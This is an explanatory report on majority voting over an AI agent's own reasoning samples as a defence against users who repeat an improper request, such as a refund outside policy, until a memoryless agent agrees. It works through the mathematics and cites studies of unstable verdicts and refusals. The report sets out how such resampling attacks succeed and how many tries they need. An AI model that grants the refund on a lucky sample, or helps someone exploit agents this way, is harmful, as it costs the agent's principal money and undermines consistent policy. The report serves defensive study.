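# Majority voting over an AI agent's own samples as a defence against repeated asking

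## What is an internal vote, and whom is it meant to stop?

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and AI agents, does not always give the same answer to the same request. Companies let agents make decisions that involve money, such as whether to change a booking or refund a purchase. If an agent refuses an improper request nine times out of ten, a person with unlimited attempts can keep asking until it agrees.

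An internal vote is a defence in which the agent, before responding, works through a request several times in private, starting from the beginning each time, and acts on the most common conclusion. The outsider sees only that conclusion. Researchers introduced the underlying method, self-consistency, in 2022 to raise scores on arithmetic and commonsense questions, and most later work has also studied it for accuracy. This report therefore derives the probabilities of exploitation below from the same mathematics rather than taking them from published measurements.

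### Why the same request gets different answers

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, draw the possibilities as a tree in which the root is the request, each branch adds one token, and a finished answer is a path from the root to a tip. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable branch. Sampling picks the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so two runs on the same request can follow different paths.

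A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. If token i has the score u_i, sampling at temperature T picks it with probability

exp(u_i / T) / Σ_j exp(u_j / T).

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, and one scores 2 higher than the other. At a temperature of 1, the model picks the higher-scoring token 88% of the time. At 0.5 this rises to 98%, and at 2 it falls to 73%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of picking that token approaches 100%, and sampling becomes greedy decoding.

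Setting the temperature to zero does not fully stop an agent from giving different answers to the same request. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task, at temperature zero wherever the model allowed it, and found that agents often succeeded on one run and failed on the next. Rounding in computer arithmetic, the way a busy server groups requests and the order in which the hardware schedules operations can all change which token a model picks when two are almost equally likely. Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, do not let the user set a temperature at all. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a study of systems that check contracts against company policy, also reports decisions that changed between identical calls at temperature zero. With simple prompting, the instability clustered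 on ambiguous pairings of policy and clause, and one would expect decisions under a refund policy to be unstable in ambiguous cases too.

Most of this randomness doesn't affect the decision. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, produced on competition mathematics. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads across others. More than half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, while one in five exceeded 0.672, roughly the entropy of a 60–40 choice between two tokens. The paper calls the uncertain tokens forking tokens, and they were often words like "however", "suppose" and "since", where an argument can change direction. The method in *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) writes one chain first and then samples alternatives from the places where the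 model was least confident. But *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were involved in planning; most of the rest varied the phrasing or the details of a calculation. Two chains can therefore read quite differently and still reach the same answer.

The forks that change the conclusion seem to come early. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 chains on each of 60 competition problems from two small reasoning models. When the first reasoning step pointed to a wrong answer, final accuracy was on average 40% lower. To check that the first step caused the drop, they supplied a correct solution as the first step, with its final number either unchanged or shifted by 1 or 10. The shift cut one model's accuracy from 94.8% to 28.5% and the other's from 71.4% to 37.0%.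 These models had seven and eight billion parameters and were doing mathematics, so the size of the effect may be quite different in a current agent reading a returns policy. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) cites older findings that decisions settle early in the chain, but treats this as an assumption to re-examine and asks the model for its verdict after each successive portion of its reasoning. *Thought Anchors* (2025) offers a more direct test, restarting the chain many times from each sentence to see how the distribution of final answers changes.

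### The outside resampler

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's support agent to refund headphones bought ninety days ago. The shop's policy allows thirty days, and no exception applies. The agent reads the request, the order record and the policy, reasons about them, and either grants or refuses the refund. It will probably refuse if its reasoning starts with the expired return window, but it might not if its reasoning starts with the customer's long history of purchases. The agent keeps no record of the conversation after it ends.

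An outside resampler is someone who repeats a request to an agent that has no memory of earlier tries and keeps the answer they like best. The refund is an exploitable answer because it benefits the resampler at the expense of the agent or its principal (the party it acts for, here the shop). Let p be the probability that one reasoning sample ends in the exploitable answer on a given request, and let n be the number of times the resampler asks. The headphones example uses an illustrative value of p = 0.1.

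Rabanser and colleagues use a similar invented case, an airline agent that approves the same refund request on three attempts out of five. They are concerned with the airline's legal exposure and fairness between customers, and they leave adversarial attacks out of scope. The outside resampler only has to ask the same polite question in a new window, without the hidden instructions or forged documents of a usual attack.

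The chance of success follows in three lines. One try fails with probability 1 − p. Since the agent remembers nothing, the tries are independent, and all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each try has probability p of producing the refund, a user who keeps resampling until it arrives needs 1/p tries on average. With p = 0.1, the average is ten tries, and about half of such users would have the refund by the seventh.

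| p | Average tries needed, 1/p | Chance of success within 10 tries | Chance of success within 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 65% | 99.997% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.6% | 63% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A hundred tries against the headphone policy are almost sure to work. For small p, the chance of success is close to n times p, so cutting p tenfold means a resampler must make about ten times as many tries for the same chance of success. Whether that is enough depends on how much effort each try takes, since a person typing into a chat window may give up after five refusals but a script will keep trying.

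The same arithmetic makes the weakness easy to miss before an agent is deployed. A tester who submits the headphone request once has a 90% chance of seeing a correct refusal, and needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one refund. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends repeated runs for this reason, with more runs where results vary or mistakes are more serious.

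### How self-consistency works

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the procedure. The system sends the same request to one model k times, with sampling switched on, so that each run produces its own chain of reasoning. It extracts the final answer from each chain, discards the reasoning, and returns the most common answer. In symbols, if a_1, …, a_k are the extracted answers, the output is the answer a that maximises the number of i with a_i = a. For the headphones with k = 5, the chains might end in refuse, refuse, grant, refuse, refuse. The agent then refuses, without telling the customer that one chain ended in grant.

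One of the paper's examples shows how voting can improve accuracy. Henry stops 20 miles into a 60-mile bike trip and again 15 miles before the end, and the model has to work out how far apart the stops are. The greedy chain of PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, answered 40. Two sampled chains did the subtraction in different ways and both got the correct answer, 25. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, a single greedy chain from that model scored 56.5%, and a vote over 40 sampled chains scored 74.4%. The result is old, but the method is still in use, and Xiao and Zhu list it as one of two widely used ways to choose among sampled chains. The other is best-of-N, in which the system rates every chain with a scoring function and keeps the highest-rated one. An outsider who repeatedly samples the shop's agent is in effect running best-of-N, with their own interest as the scoring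 function.

In the refund case, voting protects the decision because the model reaches the exploitable answer less often than the other one. Wang and colleagues supposed that the gain from voting arises because correct chains tend to agree while mistaken ones scatter over many wrong answers. That explanation does not apply to the refund, where the only answers are "grant" and "refuse", so all mistaken chains reach the same one.

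Voting also needs answers that a program can match and count. The original method applies to problems with a fixed set of possible answers. A decision to grant or refuse fits, but an email to the customer does not, because its wording can vary from sample to sample. A practical design would vote on the decision and then write the email.

The vote works as a defence only if it takes place inside the agent, before anything is returned to the customer. An agent that showed the customer all five conclusions, or let the customer pick one, would give a resampler five tries in a single request. When the vote is hidden, a resampler who asks n times makes the agent generate k × n chains but sees only n answers, each the winner of its own vote. The tail after voting, q(k), is the probability that a vote of k samples returns the exploitable answer. Unless stated otherwise, k is odd, so that a choice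 between two answers cannot end in a draw. With only one sample there is nothing to vote on, so q(1) = p. The resampler's chance of success becomes 1 − (1 − q(k))^n, and the average number of tries becomes 1/q(k). If there are two possible answers and p is below one half, q(k) is smaller than p for any odd k of three or more.

### Accuracy and stability

Voting selects the most common answer among the samples, whether or not it is correct. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the samples estimate the model's own distribution of answers to the request. As their number grows, the winner settles on the mode, the answer the model gives most often. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4% because the mode was often right when the greedy chain was wrong. The mode also depends on temperature,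 which reshapes the whole distribution. The same paper finds that accuracy after many votes differs from one temperature to another, and warns that low temperatures, which need fewer votes to settle, risk amplifying the model's biases.

The measure of outcome consistency that Rabanser and colleagues use separates stability (whether the answer is the same each time) from accuracy (whether it is right). For each task, they take the share s of runs that succeed, compute (2s − 1)², and average the results over tasks. An agent that refuses the headphone refund nine times in ten scores 0.64 on that request, while an agent that always refuses and an agent that always pays both score 1.

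Steady failure is fairly common in current agents. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical tasks, compares the share of tasks an agent solved at least once in three attempts with the share it solved all three times. For GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, the two figures were equal on one group of tasks, so no task in that group had mixed results. On another group, 11 of the 13 agents solved no task in all three attempts, and the failures recurred from attempt to attempt.

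People merge the two aims partly because they tend to go together. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) tested six models on 19 tool-using tasks and found 90.2% correctness where the structure of the agents' tool calls was highly consistent across runs, against 61.2% where it was not. In 2022, Wang and colleagues had noticed that the share of reasoning chains agreeing with the winning answer tracked accuracy closely enough to serve as a rough gauge of the model's confidence. This kind of correlation helps someone decide which answers to double-check, but it is a poor guarantee against a resampler, who can look for the exceptions.

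Rabanser and colleagues contrast two agents that are both right 60% of the time. One always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while the other has a 60% chance of succeeding on any task. This difference matters more for exploitation than for accuracy. Suppose each task is an unjustified refund request and each failure is a payout. Someone who makes the same request five times has a 92% chance (1 − 0.6^5) of getting at least one payout from the erratic agent. A vote helps there because refusal is that agent's most common answer to every request. With the predictable agent, neither asking again nor adding a vote changes the outcome, because that agent always refuses the same 60% of requests and always pays the other 40%.

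## How much does a majority vote shrink the chance of an exploitable answer?

If each reasoning sample grants the headphone refund with probability 0.1, a majority vote of five samples grants it with probability 0.0086, and a vote of 21 grants it about once in 740,000 requests. These calculations assume that the agent chooses only between "grant" and "refuse", and that the samples are independent, meaning that once that probability is known, one sample's conclusion gives no further information about the next. Requests with three or more possible answers need a different calculation, because an answer can then win without a majority.

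### The binomial tail

With three samples, the agent grants the refund if at least two chains end in "grant". The probability that exactly two do is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027, since any of the three can be the one that ends in a refusal. The probability that all three do is 0.1³ = 0.001. The total is q(3) = 0.028, a little over a quarter of p.

For any odd k, the chance that exactly i of the k samples are exploitable is C(k, i) p^i (1 − p)^(k − i), where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i chains out of k. The exploitable answer wins whenever i is at least (k + 1)/2, so

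q(k) = Σ C(k, i) p^i (1 − p)^(k − i), summed over i from (k + 1)/2 to k.

*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) uses the same sum, with the correct answer in place of the exploitable one, to explain why self-consistency scores rise with the number of samples. The values for four levels of p are as follows.

| p | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 11 | k = 21 | k = 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
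| 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.0086 | 0.00030 | 0.0000014 | 10⁻²⁴ |
| 0.2 | 0.104 | 0.058 | 0.012 | 0.00097 | 8 × 10⁻¹² |
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.247 | 0.174 | 0.021 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.753 | 0.826 | 0.979 |

At p = 0.1, a handful of votes removes most of the chance that the majority grants the request. At p = 0.4, where the model refuses more often than it grants, 21 votes only reduce that chance from 0.4 to 0.174, and it takes about a hundred to reach 2%. At p = 0.6, voting increases the chance, because the model grants more often than it refuses. At exactly p = 0.5, the chance stays at 0.5 however many samples the agent draws.

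The actual chance of a wrong refund would be far higher than 10⁻²⁴, because the formula leaves out other causes, such as a bug in the code that counts the votes. Those causes would become more likely than a wrong majority long before the formula's result got that small.

### Three shortcuts

Anyone choosing k for a real agent should compute the exact sum, which a spreadsheet can do. Simpler expressions help show why the tail shrinks as it does.

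Write m for (k + 1)/2, the number of votes that wins. The exploitable answer can win only if some group of m chains all reach it. Any particular group does so with probability p^m, and there are C(k, m) groups, so

q(k) ≤ C(k, m) p^m.

This overcounts the outcomes in which more than m chains are exploitable, but those are rare when p is small, so the expression is a close approximation as well as an upper limit. With five votes, q(5) is then roughly proportional to p cubed. If p falls tenfold, from 0.1 to 0.01, perhaps because the shop has written a clearer policy, q(5) falls about 870-fold, from 0.0086 to 0.0000099. Voting therefore increases the proportional benefit of any measure that lowers p.

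The approximation becomes useless as p approaches one half, where it can exceed 1. Chernoff's bound, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent random events strays from its average, works for every p below one half. Mulzer (2018), in *Five Proofs of Chernoff's Bound with Applications*, gives a short proof due to Chvátal, which here runs as follows. Pick a number τ of at least 1 and multiply each term of the tail by τ^(i − k/2). Every term in the tail has i above k/2, so the sum can only grow. Next add the terms for smaller i, which are all positive, so that the sum runs from 0 to k. The binomial theorem turns the result into (pτ + 1 − p)^k / τ^(k/2). The choice τ = (1 − p)/p makes this as small as possible and leaves

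q(k) ≤ (4p(1 − p))^(k/2).

For p = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.6^k. This overstates the tail by a factor of 9 at k = 5 and 16 at k = 21, but it shrinks at the right rate for large k, because each further pair of votes multiplies the true tail by a factor that approaches 4p(1 − p), or 0.36.

A looser bound, named after the statistician Wassily Hoeffding, follows in one more step. Since 4p(1 − p) equals 1 − 4(1/2 − p)², and 1 − x is never more than e^(−x),

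q(k) ≤ exp(−2k(1/2 − p)²).

In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove this form for votes over one model's own samples. They study models that train on their own majority answers.

| p and k | Exact tail | Small-p approximation | Chernoff | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.01, k = 5 | 0.0000099 | 0.000010 | 0.00031 | 0.091 |
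| p = 0.1, k = 11 | 0.00030 | 0.00046 | 0.0036 | 0.030 |
| p = 0.1, k = 21 | 0.0000014 | 0.0000035 | 0.000022 | 0.0012 |
| p = 0.4, k = 101 | 0.021 | above 1 | 0.127 | 0.133 |

The small-p approximation works best when exploitable answers are rare and votes are short. Chernoff's bound shows how the tail behaves as k grows, for any p below one half. Hoeffding's bound is much too high for rare events, by a factor of almost 900 at p = 0.1 and k = 21. But it almost matches Chernoff's when p is near one half, and it shows directly how the number of votes needed depends on the distance between p and one half.

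### What a hundred tries achieve

The next table puts these tails into the resampler's chance of success, 1 − (1 − q(k))^n, for p = 0.1.

| Votes, k | Average tries needed, 1/q(k) | Success in 100 tries | Success in 10,000 tries | Success in 1,000,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 99.997% | about 100% | about 100% |
| 5 | 117 | 58% | about 100% | about 100% |
| 11 | 3,400 | 2.9% | 95% | about 100% |
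| 21 | 740,000 | 0.014% | 1.3% | 74% |
| 31 | 146 million | 0.00007% | 0.007% | 0.7% |

With a majority vote of five, the agent refuses 99.1% of requests, so testing it once makes the defence look stronger than it is against repeated asking. A customer who asks a hundred times will more likely than not get the refund. A vote of eleven cuts that customer's chance to 3%, but a script that sends ten thousand requests will probably still succeed.

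The product n·q(k), the expected number of refunds in n tries, summarises the contest. The chance of at least one success can never exceed it. It also cannot fall below 1 − e^(−n·q(k)), by an inequality that Mulzer uses for repeated trials. When the product is small the two limits almost meet, so keeping the resampler's chance below some level ε comes down to keeping n·q(k) below ε. Putting Chernoff's bound in place of q(k) and solving for k gives a number of votes that is always enough:

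k ≥ 2 ln(n/ε) / ln(1/(4p(1 − p))).

The number of votes needed grows only logarithmically with the number of tries. Calculating the tail probabilities exactly gives the same pattern with fewer votes. To keep n·q(k) at or below 5% when p = 0.1, the agent needs 7 votes against 10 tries, 11 against 100, 15 against 1,000, 19 against 10,000, 23 against 100,000 and 29 against a million. Each tenfold increase in tries therefore requires four to six more samples per request. For every two votes the agent adds, the resampler needs roughly three times as many tries.

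The same logarithmic growth appears in work on long tasks, where a single wrong step ruins the result. Each step is another chance for the agent to go wrong, much as each try is another chance for a resampler to win. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system called MAKER that samples answers to each step until one leads by a set number of votes. The lead it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, and remains practical for a million steps even when the model gets almost one step in ten wrong. The lead differs from k, which counts all the votes, but in both cases a modest increase in voting offsets a large increase in the number of chances to fail.

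This favourable exchange depends heavily on p. Keeping a hundred tries to the same 5% takes 11 votes at p = 0.1, 25 at p = 0.2, 63 at p = 0.3, about 265 at p = 0.4 and about 1,080 at p = 0.45. Over the last three steps, each halving of the distance to one half roughly quadruples the votes. Hoeffding's bound predicts this. Solved for k, it gives

k ≥ ln(n/ε) / (2(1/2 − p)²),

so the number of votes grows as 1/(1/2 − p)².

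After k votes, "refuse" leads "grant" by k(1 − 2p) on average, but chance moves that lead up or down by an amount proportional to the square root of k. The average lead is large compared with this variation only when the square root of k is large compared with 1/(1 − 2p). Squaring both sides gives the rule that k must be large compared with 1/(1 − 2p)².

Voting needs many samples to settle a near tie, and a better analysis of the same vote would not change that. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, write Δ for the gap between the probabilities of the correct answer and its nearest rival, which is 1 − 2p when there are two answers. They prove that 2 ln(1/δ)/Δ² samples are enough for the vote to be right with probability at least 1 − δ. They also prove that with 1/Δ² samples or fewer, there are cases in which the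 vote's probability of failing does not shrink as Δ does.

Huang and colleagues count this against self-consistency, because best-of-N, which keeps the highest-scoring sample, needs only about 1/Δ samples to find the correct answer. Their comparison assumes a scoring function that prefers the correct answer. Best-of-N is fast because that answer has to appear only once. This speed is dangerous for a shop when someone keeps asking its agent the same question, because that person is in effect running best-of-N on the agent. A vote is slower because an answer has to appear repeatedly to win.

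### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, asked how the size of a jury affects its chance of reaching the right verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern statement of his result. Suppose each juror has the same probability of being right, this probability is greater than one half, and the jurors are right or wrong independently of one another. Then the probability that the majority is right rises towards 1 as the jury grows from one odd size to the next.

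Optimistic accounts tend to leave out the theorem's second half, which covers jurors who are each right less than half of the time. Adding such jurors makes the majority more likely to be wrong, and its chance of being right approaches 0 as the jury grows. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) combines the two halves into a threshold. If each sample is right more than half of the time, majority voting can reach any reliability short of certainty, and the number of samples needed grows logarithmically as the permitted error shrinks. If each sample is right half of the time or less, voting never improves on a single sample.

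Both halves follow from asking what two extra votes can change. Suppose k = 2m − 1 samples are in and the agent draws two more. The result can flip only if the existing votes were one apart. If "grant" was ahead by one, with m votes, two new refusals overturn it. If "grant" was behind by one, with m − 1 votes, two new grants put it ahead. Subtracting the first probability from the second gives

q(k + 2) − q(k) = (2p − 1) C(k, m) (p(1 − p))^m.

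The other factors on the right are positive, so the change has the same sign as 2p − 1. Each added pair of votes therefore lowers the chance of an exploitable answer when p is below one half and raises it when p is above one half. At p = 0.4, going from one vote to three changes that chance by −0.2 × 0.24 = −0.048, from 0.4 to 0.352, which matches the first table.

The vote makes whichever answer already leads more likely, which protects the shop in the headphone case. If a sad story in the customer's message pushed p up to 0.6, the same vote of 21 would raise the payout rate to 83%. A resampler would then need fewer tries than against an agent that did not vote.

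Wang, Wang and colleagues repeatedly trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, towards its own majority answers on competition problems where those answers were almost always wrong. The share of samples agreeing with the majority rose towards 100%, while accuracy fell to zero. An agent that does not learn from its votes avoids this compounding effect, but each vote still amplifies the most common answer, even when it is wrong.

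The agent cannot tell from agreement among the chains which half of the theorem applies, because a vote will usually be close to unanimous both at p = 0.02 and at p = 0.98. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that reasoning can make agreement even weaker evidence of correctness. Althoubi switched reasoning mode on and off in models with fixed weights and collected 74,944 samples over five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to coincide with reasoning on. This matters less for the refund, where there are only two possible answers and all wrong answers coincide anyway, but it is still a reason not to treat a unanimous vote as a sign that the decision is safe.

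### When are the samples independent?

Human juries fit Condorcet's assumptions badly. Jurors differ in ability, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, adding less able members can make a group worse. Jurors also see the same evidence, so a lying witness misleads many of them at once, which correlates their votes even if they never speak to each other.

An internal vote avoids the problem of unequal ability, since every sample comes from the same model and has the same p. The chains also share the model's misunderstandings, because they all start from the same request and policy. The binomial formula still holds as long as p refers to one particular request, because p then already includes the effect of everything that stays fixed on that request. Only the random choices made during sampling vary from chain to chain. If the agent makes those choices separately for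 each chain, the samples are independent in the sense that the formula needs.

An agent's design can remove this independence. Suppose that, to save computing time, the agent writes one opening step and continues all eleven chains from it. One time in ten, the opening dwells on the customer's loyalty, and each chain then grants the refund with probability 0.82. After any other opening, each chain grants it with probability 0.02. A single chain still grants the refund 10% of the time overall, so a test of single samples would find p = 0.1 as before. But the majority vote now grants it 9.9% of the time instead of 0.03%, because the vote nearly always goes in favour of the refund after a loyalty opening. A resampler gets a new draw of the opening with each try. This failure is realistic, since early reasoning steps seem to have a large influence on the conclusion, as Liao and colleagues found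 for mathematics.

Aksu proves more generally that a shared cause of error leaves a minimum failure rate that no number of votes removes if and only if that cause can push the voters' accuracy below one half. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) similarly models panels of AI agents and finds that when members' errors are positively correlated, some error remains however large the panel grows. Calibrated on votes from 28 language models across four tasks, the model predicted losses on held-out cases.

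Letting chains read each other's conclusions also makes them dependent. Wang, Jain and colleagues compared self-consistency with multi-agent debate, in which copies of a model see the previous round's answers before giving new ones. With GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old at the time, the answers in debate became less varied each round. As the budget grew, self-consistency kept improving after debate had stopped improving.

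Formal proof cannot settle whether a given agent meets the independence condition. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), a paper on coding agents that improve themselves, contains a machine-checked proof of the exponential decline in majority errors. The proof derives independence from a model in which each worker fails according to its own separate random draw, but it assumes that real workers fail this way. For an internal vote, someone has to check how the software draws its samples.

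Even when the samples on each request are independent, p varies between requests, and putting an average p into the formula gives badly wrong answers. Suppose half of the improper requests a shop receives have p = 0.1 and the other half have p = 0.52. The average is 0.31, for which the formula gives a payout rate of 3.4% with 21 votes. The real rate is 29%, because voting does not reduce payouts on the second half. The overall rate falls from 31% with one sample to 27% with five, then rises to 33% with 101, because payouts on the p = 0.1 requests are already near zero while payouts on the p = 0.52 requests keep rising. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) reports the same pattern in accuracy, citing a finding by Chen and colleagues that the accuracy of majority voting can first improve and then decline as the number of calls grows.

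With unlimited votes, the shop in this example would pay out on half of all improper requests, those with p above one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes the corresponding limit for juries, where a very large group is right about as often as the evidence before it favours the right answer. The share of requests with p above one half determines the long-run loss for an agent that faces ordinary customers. But a resampler who can choose what to ask will choose those requests, and each extra vote then makes the refund more certain.

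## How random are real models' decisions, and how many votes steady them?

When researchers send a model the same request many times, most requests get nearly the same answer on every run, but a minority get answers that are close to a coin toss. The average over all requests is therefore a poor guide to any one of them, and voting does little to steady the answers to that minority.

Some of these studies report a flip rate, the share of repeated runs on one request that disagree with the most common answer. For a decision with two outcomes, the flip rate estimates p if the exploitable answer is the less common one. If it is the more common one, the estimate of p is one minus the flip rate, so a low flip rate means the model usually gives the exploitable answer.

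### Hard legal questions

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which the judges had split two to one. A model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed so that other models could not recall the outcome. The researchers then asked three models which party should win, 20 times per question, at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting verdicts on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model with its temperature fixed at 1, gave conflicting verdicts on 14 of the 50 questions it received.

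A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The models had weighed the same arguments differently from run to run. One free-speech case depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, and each model found that it did in some runs and did not in others. The headphone request requires less judgement because the return window has closed and no exception applies, but it would require much more if the policy allowed late returns "for good reason".

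A question counts as unstable in these percentages whether its 20 runs split 19 to 1 or 10 to 10. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 had disproportionately many questions just short of unanimity, which a vote settles easily. Twenty runs can also miss rare answers. If a question had a 1% chance of the other verdict on each run, all 20 runs would still agree 82% of the time.

The three models were mostly unstable on different questions. If instability were independent across models, about 11.5 questions would have been unstable for all three. The actual number was 24, but the correlation between any two models' stability was still below 0.2. A team that tests one model therefore learns little about which requests another would be unstable on, and has to repeat the test when it changes models.

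Models seem to share confident mistakes much more than they share uncertainty about particular requests. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models that grade written work with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities and writes no text. On the verdicts where Jev was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if errors were independent. Switching models may change which requests are uncertain but leave many of the confidently wrong answers in place, and a vote cannot correct those.

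### Newer models

The legal study used models from 2024. Their successors still vary from run to run, but differences in the tasks make it hard to measure how much they have improved.

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, invented cases in which two patients need the same scarce treatment and one has an unhealthy habit. Seven models ran both with and without extended reasoning, making 19 configurations. Each answered every case in ten fresh sessions at temperature 1. The most common answer made up a median of 63% to 84% of the runs, depending on the question. The models answered on five-point or seven-point scales, so "agree" and "strongly agree" counted as different answers. An agent that can only grant or refuse would probably repeat its most common answer more often.

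In *Robots in the City* (2026), two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma4-26B, chose between pairs of images showing a delivery robot, a humanoid robot or no robot. When the researchers repeated a choice with the images in the same places, the models chose the same image 81% and 82% of the time. A flip rate of about 11% on every choice would produce that consistency, but the models were much less certain about some pairs than others. Repeats matched 93% and 94% of the time between the delivery robot and the humanoid, where one of the two won most trials, but 65% and 71% of the time between the delivery robot and no robot, which won about equally often. Swapping the images left and right reduced consistency to 74% and 75% over all pairs, and to 52% and 61% for the closer pair, which suggests that the models partly preferred a side.

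Even the best current models are less consistent than you would expect from their usual scores. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in families of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated runs and all the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%. This stricter measure matters less to an honest user, who can try again, than to a shop facing a resampler, who needs only one lapse to succeed.

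That benchmark exaggerates how often models fail on ordinary simple questions, because it includes a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Also, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which matters little to an agent that reads order records and a written policy.

### Refusals

A refund decision resembles a model's choice between helping with a prohibited request and refusing it. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. Each model answered each request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled each response as refusing, partly complying or complying. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 responses.

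Temperature accounted for much of the variation but not all of it. Between 5% and 12% of requests received mixed labels across five runs at temperature 0, compared with 13% to 24% at temperature 1. The labelling added some noise. For one of the four models, the judging model gave different labels to 3.6% of the pairs of identical responses. Partial compliance, the middle category, also inflates the figures. Counting it as refusal cut the average share of mixed requests from 24.9% to 11.4%.

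The instability was concentrated in requests where the rule is unclear. Among 112 requests related to copyright, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. Yagubyan's results below show a similar split between clear and contested cases, and a shop's agent will probably show one too. It may refuse a refund on a ninety-day-old purchase almost every time but decide inconsistently when a customer noticed a fault on day 29 and reported it on day 32.

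### Fifty runs per decision

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) repeated each decision more often than the studies above. Developers often use a language model as a judge, showing it two answers to a question and asking which is better. The study used 29 such comparisons, on tasks from coding to ethics. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each judged every comparison 50 times at temperature 1.

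The mean flip rate was 13.6%, but the medians were only 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in all 50 runs on eight comparisons, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on ten. Each model also had eight comparisons with a flip rate above 20%, and the highest rates were 46% and 56%. A rate above 50% is possible because the judge could also declare a tie. Yagubyan split the comparisons at a flip rate of 10% into 14 easy ones, which averaged 2.9%, and 15 hard ones, which averaged 23.6%.

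Because of this spread, a vote of eleven almost eliminates the unwanted answer on some requests and barely reduces it on others. If each comparison were a two-way choice, the binomial formula would give the less common verdict about one chance in 630,000 of winning the vote at a flip rate of 4%, and a 39% chance at a flip rate of 46%.

Lowering the temperature to zero reduced the mean flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, over ten runs per comparison. One comparison still split evenly. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning and tried them on ten of the comparisons, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. For an agent, p therefore depends on how a request is worded. A customer who rephrases the story about the headphones gets a new p as well as a new sample, and some wordings may have a p above one half.

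Two features of the design raise the flip rates above what an agent would show on an ordinary, fixed request. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so a judge that always chose the first answer would have a flip rate of about 50%, even if it always gave the same verdict on an identical prompt. Position had a statistically significant effect on 24 of the 29 comparisons, so some of the measured flipping comes from the shuffle, as it did when the images changed sides in *Robots in the City*. The pairs were also deliberately close in quality. The two sets of answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 when scored separately on a ten-point scale, so the study is a good test of contested decisions but a poor estimate of how often a model changes its answer on routine ones.

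### How many votes match the long-run verdict?

Yagubyan used the recorded runs to draw a reliability curve, which shows how often a short vote gives the same verdict as a long one. For each number of votes, a simulation picked that many of the 50 runs at random and compared their majority with the majority of all 50, repeating this 500 times. One run matched the long-run verdict 86.6% of the time on average. Reaching 90% took three votes, and reaching 95% took eleven.

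Larsen drew a similar curve for refusals by one of the four models, Llama 3.1 8B, using the majority decision across its 20 runs as the reference. The table compares both curves with the values the binomial formula gives if every request is a two-way choice with the same flip rate. Those values were calculated for this report from each study's single-run figure.

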